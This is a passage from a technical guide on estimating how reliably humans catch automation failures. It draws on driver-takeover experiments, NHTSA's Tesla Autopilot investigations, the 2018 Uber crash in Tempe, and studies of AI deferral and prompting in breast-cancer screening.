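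The same test results could give a much better figure for a car with a different mix of handovers. If 90% of handovers occurred at the end of the motorway, 5% after camera faults, 3% at roadworks and 2% in fog, the figure would be about 2.5%. The drivers are identical in both cases, so readers can't calculate the figure from a company's takeover experiment, however impressive, unless the company also publishes its mix of handovers.

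The estimate of 14.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 drivers in the two hard scenarios. Assigning about 320 of the 400 drivers to those scenarios would have reduced the margin to about 2.7 points.

### How many drivers a claim needs

The figures of 29 and 299 drivers for the ISO 26262 classes apply when every driver tested succeeds. If the failure probability is p, the chance that n independent drivers all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5% or less. With p = 0.1 and 29 drivers, it is 4.7%. If any driver fails, the required number of drivers rises quickly.

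| Failures seen | Drivers needed to support a rate below 0.1 | Drivers needed to support a rate below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The researchers must fix the number of drivers in advance. If they keep adding drivers until the test passes, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A small test is also likely to reject a good fallback. If drivers fail 5% of the time, half the claimed limit, the chance that 29 of them all succeed is 23%.

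An assessor who does not know the mix of handovers can test 29 drivers in the hardest scenario alone. If all of them cope, the limit of 0.1 holds for any mix, as long as that scenario is the hardest. Most published experiments are too small to support a claim of 0.01. Even if all 118 drivers recruited by Schnebelen and colleagues had avoided a collision, the result would support only a failure rate below about 0.025, and only for the scenario tested.

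The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and represent real handovers. Repeated trials with the same person are not independent. For example, if 15% of drivers always failed and the others never did, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1% in a test of 29 different drivers, but 61% if three drivers shared the 29 trials.

The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per driver and r is the correlation between two trials by the same driver. If r were 0.1, the 1,312 takeovers recorded by Sun and colleagues would count as only about 320 independent ones. The correction does not account for learning. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, two earlier meta-analyses found that people take over better with practice, so a driver's twentieth takeover poorly predicts how they would handle their first.

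People in experiments also know what is coming. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator study in which each person took over nine times, with each request coming 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Participants had already practised for ten minutes and had been told to drop the memory task as soon as a request came. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds on 37 people, and a countdown showed them how long they had left. Someone whose car has driven itself every day for months without a request has no recent practice at taking over and little reason to expect a request.

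The volunteers also tend to be in good shape. Those in Sun's experiment were 20 to 35 years old, had slept regularly and had drunk no alcohol for a day. Real handovers will involve tired, ill and elderly drivers. Schnebelen and colleagues found that spatial working memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage helped predict who would avoid a collision. A sample of fit young people could therefore easily have a lower failure rate than the public.

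Excluding drivers from the results can remove the failures that an assessor is looking for. Schnebelen and colleagues left out five of their 118 drivers because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, which included losing control and not responding. This was reasonable in a study of mental abilities. In a safety test, losing control is a failure, and so is not responding, unless the car can then stop safely by itself. If all five drivers had failed this way, they would make up 4.2% of the sample, too many to support a claimed failure probability of 0.01 even if everyone else had coped.

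Finally, the scenarios may be too mild. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) describes eight realistic events, including cyclists, roadworks, a sensor error on a curve and missing lane markings. But the road had no other traffic in the driver's direction, so that participants could avoid any obstacle by moving into the next lane. A perfect record from 29 drivers on that road would support a claim of 0.1 only for handovers when the next lane is free.

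## Judging people who must notice the failure themselves

A takeover request gives the driver two pieces of information: something is wrong, and it is wrong now. In a silent failure the person has to work this out from the road, the instruments or the way the machine is behaving. Let D be the probability that the person does not notice in time, and F the probability that they notice but still respond badly. F is a share of the cases they notice, so:

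P(person fails, given a silent failure) = D + (1 − D) × F

Takeover experiments with an alert measure only F. In the invented example with four scenarios, drivers failed in 14.7% of requested takeovers. If the same drivers overlooked 30% of silent failures, they would fail to handle about 40% of them (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.147). The real figure would probably be higher, because a driver who notices late has less time to respond.

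Good automation also tends to raise D, as Bainbridge predicted, and psychologists have since measured the effect.

### Watching a machine that usually works

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the classic experiment, which used a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched the engine gauges and dealt with most of the faults. Participants had to catch those it missed. For some participants, the program's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

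After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation detected roughly a third of its misses, compared with about four fifths for the people whose automation varied. Psychologists call this complacency, meaning that people check automation less than they should because it seems dependable. In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges, and they detected the misses very well at any level of reliability. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and the people with other work to do had moved their attention to that work.

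An assessor should not copy these detection rates into a safety argument. Even the better program missed one fault in eight, so participants saw a failure every few minutes, whereas a driver may go for months without one. The laboratory rates are therefore probably higher than a driver would achieve. On the other hand, participants had no crash to fear, which may have made them less vigilant than a driver.

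A driver who is watching the road may still fail to prevent a collision. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers each supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. The car in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

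Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. D should therefore cover understanding as well as seeing, because a driver has noticed a failure only when they realise that the car will not act. Some drivers may have judged that a bag was harmless to run over, in which case the true failure rate would be lower than 28%. With 76 drivers, the margin of error is also wide, from about 19% to 39%. Still, the result shows that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel does not prove that a person is ready.

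Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a city simulator, with six silent failures each. In one failure, a pedestrian crossed against a red light in plain view, and in another, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue such as the parked vehicle, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night, with identical traffic.

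The paper counts 218 events, and drivers did nothing in 32 of them, or about 15%. But 48 drivers with six events each should give 288 events, so 70 are missing. The rate of missed failures would be 11% if drivers took over in all 70, and 35% if they took over in none.

The odds of a driver taking over were about 15 times lower at night than by day, and about nine times lower for hidden hazards than for visible ones. A driver with a 97% chance of taking over by day would have about a 68% chance at night. Cameras also tend to work less well in the dark, so night driving is a good candidate for a separate class in the calculation.

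The failure rate is probably too low for ordinary drivers, because Wang and colleagues let everyone practise one silent failure beforehand and then presented another every few minutes. They also counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel by ten degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way, and the simulator paused at that point. The average lead time was only 1.1 seconds. If that is the time left before the collision, as it appears to be, some of the drivers counted as successful would have crashed anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence about D than about whether anyone would have been hurt.

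### Which skills fade

A person who notices a failure still has to know what to do. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

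Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. They also struggled to decide which navigation step came next and to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

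This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected hand control to suffer too. But she was describing operators of slow industrial processes, whereas airline pilots had usually learned to fly by hand long before they depended on automation. The finding weakens the case for relying on a person to detect silent failures, because that job requires recognising a failed instrument. A check flight that tests only whether the pilot can hold altitude and heading would miss the skills that had faded. With 16 pilots, the experiment can show which skills to test but is too small to give failure probabilities for them. The link between mind-wandering and skill loss is only a correlation, so it does not prove that inattention caused the loss.

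### Whether more automation makes its failures worse

If automation makes its human backup less reliable, more automation should make that person less reliable still. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked a system's degree of automation as low if it only gathered or displayed information, higher if it also interpreted the information, and higher still if it chose or carried out an action.

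With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together did better at routine work, and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had been working with more automation did worse and understood the situation less well. The harm seemed most likely when the automation went beyond interpreting information to choosing what to do. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It has become a standard assumption. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 human-factors papers, repeats that higher automation lowers workload but raises the chance of missing a failure.

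Jamieson and Skraaning disputed that the effect applies to real work. Most of the evidence came from simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, where the predicted trade-off did not appear. Trained crews have procedures, colleagues and years of plant knowledge that a student watching four gauges lacks.

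Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used, how it measured the operators' grasp of the situation and its lack of a measure of routine performance. They also thought it might have had too few participants to detect the effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support. Skraaning and Jamieson later argued more broadly, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, that researchers had mostly studied simple, isolated malfunctions, while automation in industry fails in more complicated ways.

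The objection about sample size is serious, because failing to find an effect in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none. But the meta-analysis is still not good evidence about control rooms, since hardly anyone had tested the effect there. Onnasch and colleagues also combined results by statistical significance, so their analysis supports the direction of the effect but does not estimate how much worse people perform.

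For a safety argument, that size matters more than the direction. Suppose more automation makes silent failures ten times rarer. The system gets safer unless the person's conditional failure probability rises at least tenfold. Such a rise is conceivable if the probability started at 1%. If it started at 28%, as in Victor's experiment, it can rise at most 3.6 times before the person fails every time, so the system gets safer even if the person is useless as a fallback.

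### What the Autopilot crash files contain

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into it in August 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 such crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average, so there was effectively no handover. A forward collision warning sounded in most cases, but only immediately before the crash.

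More detailed data existed for 11 of the 16. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine received no alert from the attention-monitoring system until the last minute before impact, and four of those received none at all during that period of Autopilot use. These drivers had mostly done what the car's monitoring required. As with Victor's drivers, having their hands on the wheel did not mean they were about to act.

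The investigation then grew to 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half, for example because the other driver was at fault or there was too little data, and sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number | What happened to the handover |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | Autopilot did not deal with the hazard, and the driver acted late or not at all |
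| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | The driver took over the steering without realising it |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | The car lost grip, usually leaving its lane almost at once |

Accidental switching-off is an unusual kind of silent handover because the person starts it. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering, while the cruise control maintained the car's speed. In 43 of the 55 cases that investigators studied closely, the crash came less than five seconds later. Slippery roads are a clear example of shared difficulty, since a skid is hard for both the software and the driver to handle.

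For the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined permissive automation with weak checks on the driver, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems.

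Crash files leave out the drivers who braked in time, so the 82% is not the probability that a driver fails to respond to a silent failure. Even if 999 drivers in 1,000 noticed every hazard in time, the file would consist almost entirely of drivers who did not, and most of the drivers in it would still have braked late or never.

The files show how the fallback fails. Drivers can satisfy a monitoring system without watching the road, and many of these crashes were not caused by a lack of time to respond. An assessor can use this evidence to reject a claim that hands-on-wheel detection keeps drivers attentive, but not to replace the claimed figure with another.

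### The recall and the 2026 investigation

Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about two million, in December 2023. The remedy was a software update with larger alerts, stricter monitoring in some situations and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. By January 2026 nearly 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

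The regulator doubted early on that this was enough. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes, across all three types, in cars that already had the update. When NHTSA's engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. A setting meant to prevent accidental switching-off was optional, and drivers of recalled cars had to find it in a menu.

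Twenty crashes after a remedy are little evidence that it failed unless we know how far those cars had driven. NHTSA requested weekly mileage with and without the update. Any assessor who hears that a fix "reduced crashes" or "failed to stop them" should ask for the same data.

In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded an inquiry into whether Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), detects poor visibility and alerts the driver early enough. The inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

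NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, concerns nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in. Such conditions can make it hard for both the driver and the system to see, at the same time as the system fails without warning. The agency has not yet established that the system is defective.

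The letter is also a good model of what to request from a manufacturer. In it, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Together, these intervals show how much of the time budget is gone before the driver is alerted. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. A time budget measured from an alert is irrelevant in those conditions, because no alert will come.

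### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sequence was roughly this:

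| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times and discards her earlier movements each time | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies a collision course but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down | Is looking at the road |
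| 0.02 | Is still slowing down | Turns the wheel |

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they had a problem with false alarms, which could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control. The engineers had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. During that second, the design relied on the operator to brake, but she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

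The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months earlier. It filmed the operator but seldom reviewed the recordings. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

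The operator's chance to prevent the crash depended on the software, even though a diagram would show the two as independent barriers. The software could fail for more than five seconds without warning and then hand over control 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its own braking system switched on, and the car avoided the collision in 17. Uber had disabled that system, which works without anyone watching the road, and relied on an operator who could intervene only while paying attention.

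Uber could have learned this before anyone died by sampling the recordings to estimate the share of time its operators looked away, and for how long at a time. That share gives a rough idea of D for hazards that develop within a few seconds, although it is not a conditional failure probability. Because it comes from ordinary trips, it also avoids the selection bias in crash files.

### Recoveries that nobody counts

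A conditional failure probability needs both outcomes. If C is the number of silent failures that ended in a crash and R the number from which the driver recovered, then:

P(person fails, given a silent failure) = C / (C + R)

Crash files contain only C. With 200 crashes, the probability is 20% if there were 800 recoveries and 0.02% if there were a million.

Naturalistic studies, which record people driving their own cars in everyday traffic, can supply part of R. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined roughly 19,000 Autopilot disengagements in about 20 cars. They judged nearly 9,000 of these to be tricky and concluded that the drivers had stayed alert enough to handle them. These findings help balance the evidence from crash files. But 20 or so owners who had agreed to cameras in their cars are hardly typical, and Autopilot at the time needed help so often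 that they had constant practice.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where drivers looked on 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off themselves. The drivers looked at the road less before they switched it off than afterwards. So Fridman's drivers may have been alert enough for the situations they met but still less attentive than people driving by hand.

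*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent collection of takeovers, with 16,446 by 364 drivers. Each includes video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before the system disengaged and the ten seconds after. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 cases of ordinary lane keeping or following.

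In 65.6% of the takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, though the median gap was only 0.08 seconds and partly reflects how each system responds to the pedal. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a human driver would have allowed. People seem to notice some silent failures because the car brakes later than they would.

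Danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement, and in 78.5% of them the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the five before. The choice of cases partly explains this figure, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the driver has braked enough. Over all cases with data for both periods, the share was 62.5%. Either way, the moment of disengagement is too early to record that the driver "took over successfully".

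Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 97 of them, the vehicle visible ahead in the video was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. These may have been silent failures of perception, although the recordings do not show which component was at fault.

None of this gives a failure probability, which Wang and Zhou say would require continuous records of driving. Their collection starts from disengagements, so it leaves out any hazard that the driver never noticed and the car happened to avoid. A crash file has the opposite gap, because it leaves out hazards that the driver noticed and handled in time. Dividing NHTSA's crashes by these takeovers would not fill either gap, because the two sets involve different cars, drivers and roads.

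Takeovers also cannot all be counted as recoveries, because many drivers step in out of caution when the car would have braked a moment later. The recordings cannot show what would have happened without the takeover. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes and 10,000 takeovers. If every takeover prevented a crash, drivers failed in 0.1% of the cases where they were needed. If only one in 100 did, they failed in 9%. A company that reports the lower figure has to explain how it knows that the takeovers were necessary.

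For some purposes, an assessor does not need to separate the machine's failures from the driver's. The number of crashes per mile with the automation switched on measures their joint failure rate. However, complete crash counts are hard to get. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data mostly captured crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved airbag deployment. Other manufacturers often knew even less because they relied on customers to report crashes, so comparing raw totals could penalise the company with the better records.

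Crash reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports submitted several months or more after the crashes, although the rules generally allowed one to five days, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). A crash rate calculated before those reports came in would have been too low.

Even complete records take a long time to accumulate. To claim with 95% confidence that a car and its driver together cause fewer than one serious crash in ten million miles, a company would need about 30 million miles without one. Those miles would have to be driven with the same software, in the same mix of conditions, and by people as used to the system as its future owners will be.

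## Checking AI systems that send uncertain cases to people

A driver often has only seconds to take over. An AI system that reads scans or sorts applications can instead set a case aside for a person, who may have minutes or days to decide. This deferral removes most of the time pressure, but the person still receives cases selected because they were hard for the system.

### How deferral selects hard cases

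In the simplest version, the model gives each case an answer and a confidence score. The model decides the cases that score above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. If d is the share of cases that go to the person, then:

Total error = (1 − d) × the model's error rate on the cases it keeps + d × the person's error rate on the cases they receive

Suppose a model is unsure about one case in five. The table uses invented numbers to show how many cases the model and the person would each get wrong if they decided every case alone.

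| | Model confident | Model unsure | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Model wrong | 80 (1%) | 600 (30%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| Person wrong | 160 (2%) | 340 (17%) | 500 (5%) |

With deferral, the true total is 80 + 340 = 420 errors, which is fewer than the model makes alone and 16% fewer than the person makes alone. Someone who knew only the person's overall error rate of 5% would expect 80 + 100 = 180 errors, or 64% fewer than the person makes alone.

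The 80 errors among the confident cases are silent failures, because nobody looks at those cases again. A higher threshold would send some of them to the person, but it would also send many cases that the model gets right. In this example the person errs twice as often as the model on the confident cases, so sending every case to the person would raise the total number of errors to 500.

### Estimating the person's errors as well

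Low confidence is a good reason to ask a person only if the person would do better. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu and colleagues, 2019) used eye scans of people with diabetes to show that deciding which cases to automate requires estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error on each case.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a way to train a model together with the rule for sending cases to a person. Ideally, the rule sends a case to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right, however confident the model is.

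Suppose the 2,000 unsure cases above are of two equally common types. On the first, the model is wrong 40% of the time and the person 4%. On the second, the model is wrong 20% of the time and the person 30%. Learned deferral would send the person only the first type, and total errors would fall from 420 to 80 + 40 + 200 = 320. The person's error rate on the cases they receive would fall from 17% to 4% because they would no longer receive the second type.

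The rule requires data on how well people handle each kind of case, and research is weakest on this point. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image tests, the "expert" was a program that was always right about some kinds of object and guessed on the others. More recent work often uses similar simulated experts. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), some of them never make a mistake on the final task. When the penalty for asking them is low, the system sends them nearly every case, so it is almost always right because the experts are assumed to make no mistakes.

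*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test that starts from real human answers, stored as labels for a standard set of small photographs. Each "expert" draws a label at random from one of three groups, and the researchers added noise until the experts were right only about 44% of the time. They also added visual noise to the photographs given to the model, but the people who supplied the labels had seen the clean versions. The visual noise therefore made the photographs harder for the model without affecting the human answers, which removes much of the shared difficulty that an assessor needs to measure.

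Deferral can also waste information, because either the model or the person decides and the other's information goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the model and the person each have one of two relevant facts. Any rule for choosing which of them decides gives the right answer half the time, while a predictor that combines both facts does better. In an extreme version, a patient needs treatment only if exactly one of two signs is present, so anyone who sees only one sign has to guess, even though the two signs together always give the right answer.

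### How computer prompts affect people reading mammograms

The best evidence on real people comes from breast screening, because most of the women screened have a known outcome years later. Much of this evidence concerns prompts, which in Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi's model are the computer's marks on suspicious areas. A person still decides every case, so prompting is not deferral, but the evidence shows how machine errors affect human judgement.

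In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested whether the computer's misses mislead readers. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the computer's output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the computer's output was wrong for an unusually large share of these. The readers with the computer found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers the computer had failed to mark correctly.

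An average can hide this harm. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. For the 44 less discerning readers, prompts raised the detection of 45 fairly easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discerning readers, prompts lowered the detection of 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six readers (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7 points), but it suggests that even the best reader on a team may not be a safeguard against the computer's misses.

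Those studies used older software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, that used a current commercial system. Ten readers judged 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI but only 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cases slightly less closely when they had the AI.

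Shared difficulty cannot explain the change, because the same people judged the same cancers both times. An assessor who took the conditional failure probability from unaided readers would have underestimated it by half. The experiment was small, and every reader did the unaided round first, so some other difference between the rounds could have contributed. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so readers who see fewer AI errors in their daily work may trust it more than these readers did.

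The AI's false alarms did not have this harmful effect. The share of cases wrongly marked by the AI that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a score, which may explain the rise, because a low score could reassure a reader who was already worried about that area.

A system can mislead people when it fails and still save lives overall. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, a 32-point loss on those cancers lowers the overall result by 3.2 points. A 3.6-point gain on the other 90% would make up for it.

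The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026). According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and epocrates reported that both methods cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

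These radiologists used the AI on real patients, so the result includes any effect it had on their judgement. Any harm from the AI on the cancers it missed must have been smaller than its benefit on the others. But the published totals don't show how often the radiologists also missed the cancers that the AI missed, and the trial selected cases by risk, not uncertainty. The trial therefore supports a claim about the whole system better than it supports a separate figure for the human fallback.

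People can also trust the machine too little, and a correct flag doesn't help if the person dismisses it. In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists met to decide which of the flagged women to recall. The investigators thought it reasonable to speculate that radiologists in any setting would underestimate the AI's accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*.

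### How readers do on the exams that the AI finds uncertain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested true deferral in 2025. Their AI gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty measure was necessary because neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Verboom explained in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). If the uncertainty was low, the AI decided alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam.

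The team used 41,469 old exams from the Dutch screening programme, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. The AI sent 61.9% of exams to people. The combined system recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, almost the same as standard double reading (23.9 and 6.7).

Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that on the exams where the AI was more uncertain, "radiologists also made more mistakes". The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many more. AJMC reported that double reading found 72.3% of all cancers, and RSNA gave 88.9% for the exams where the AI was certain. About 41% of the cancers were in that group, so if s is the percentage that the radiologists found among the uncertain exams:

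0.41 × 88.9 + 0.59 × s = 72.3

This gives an s of about 61%.

| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exams | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Chance that the AI scores a random cancer above a random normal exam | 96% | 87% |
| Cancers that two radiologists missed | 11% | about 39% |

The radiologists missed about 28% of all cancers but about 39% of those that the AI would have deferred to them. Of every 1,000 cancers, the AI would defer about 590 to the radiologists, who would miss about 230. At their overall miss rate, they would miss only about 165. The test half contained fewer than 200 cancers, so the 39% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the gap between the deferred cancers and the rest is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

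Deferring these exams was still the right choice. The AI found fewer cancers than double reading overall (about 62%, when set to raise equally few false alarms) but nearly as many on the exams where it was certain. It must therefore have done worse than the radiologists on the uncertain exams, even though the radiologists did much worse on those than on average.

None of these radiologists knew that an AI had selected the exams, because Verboom's team reused decisions from 2003 to 2018, when radiologists read easy and hard exams mixed together. Someone who reads only hard exams might become more alert, or might tire sooner. Verboom called for a prospective trial, which could settle this.

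Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, also reused old decisions, this time from the German screening programme. They compared a single radiologist, an AI system and a combination in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about. These are the results from two screening sites that supplied no training data.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
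|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI with deferral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

An AI that was worse than the radiologist on both measures improved both when it could pass on uncertain cases. This is good evidence that deferral can work. However, the data included only cancers that screening had found. Cancers that both original radiologists missed were left out, so the study could not count cases where the AI missed them too. Leibig and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and also that their simulation did not include how people would react to the AI. Vara, the company that developed the system, funded the study.

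Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested the opposite arrangement, where the AI decides the cases that the radiologist is unsure about. Four junior radiologists in Iran each read 300 exams. The share of cancers they found rose from 54.8% alone to 70.5% when the AI decided the uncertain exams. In a second analysis, which treated the radiologists' "uncertain" answers differently, they found 67.3% of cancers alone, and the improvement of 3.2 points with the AI was not statistically significant. The share of healthy women they cleared improved in both analyses, to 91.1%. (The abstract gives this figure for a different arrangement, for which the paper's results show 81.5%.) An assessor should check how a study scored "uncertain" answers, since the scoring method can account for most of the reported benefit.

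### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

The most direct way to measure overlap is to count how often the person and the model fail on the same items. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives these counts for 1,254 cancers. Radiologists had found 949 of them at screening, and the other 305 were interval cancers. An AI system later scored the original mammograms from 1 to 10. In the table below, any score under 10 counts as a miss by the AI.

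| | AI gave the top score | AI gave a lower score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found the cancer | 880 | 69 | 949 |
| Radiologists did not find it | 122 | 183 | 305 |
| Total | 1,002 | 252 | 1,254 |

The radiologists missed 24% of the cancers and the AI missed 20%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed the same 4.9% of cancers. They both missed 14.6%, three times as many. The radiologists missed 73% of the cancers that the AI missed.

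Part of this overlap comes from cancers that no reader could have found, because some interval cancers grow after the mammogram or do not show up on it. These are unlikely to explain all of it, since the misses would be independent only if about 10 of the 183 cancers in the shared cell had been visible (69 × 122 / 880). Counting a score below 10 as a miss is also only a rough definition, because a clinic could choose a different cut-off.

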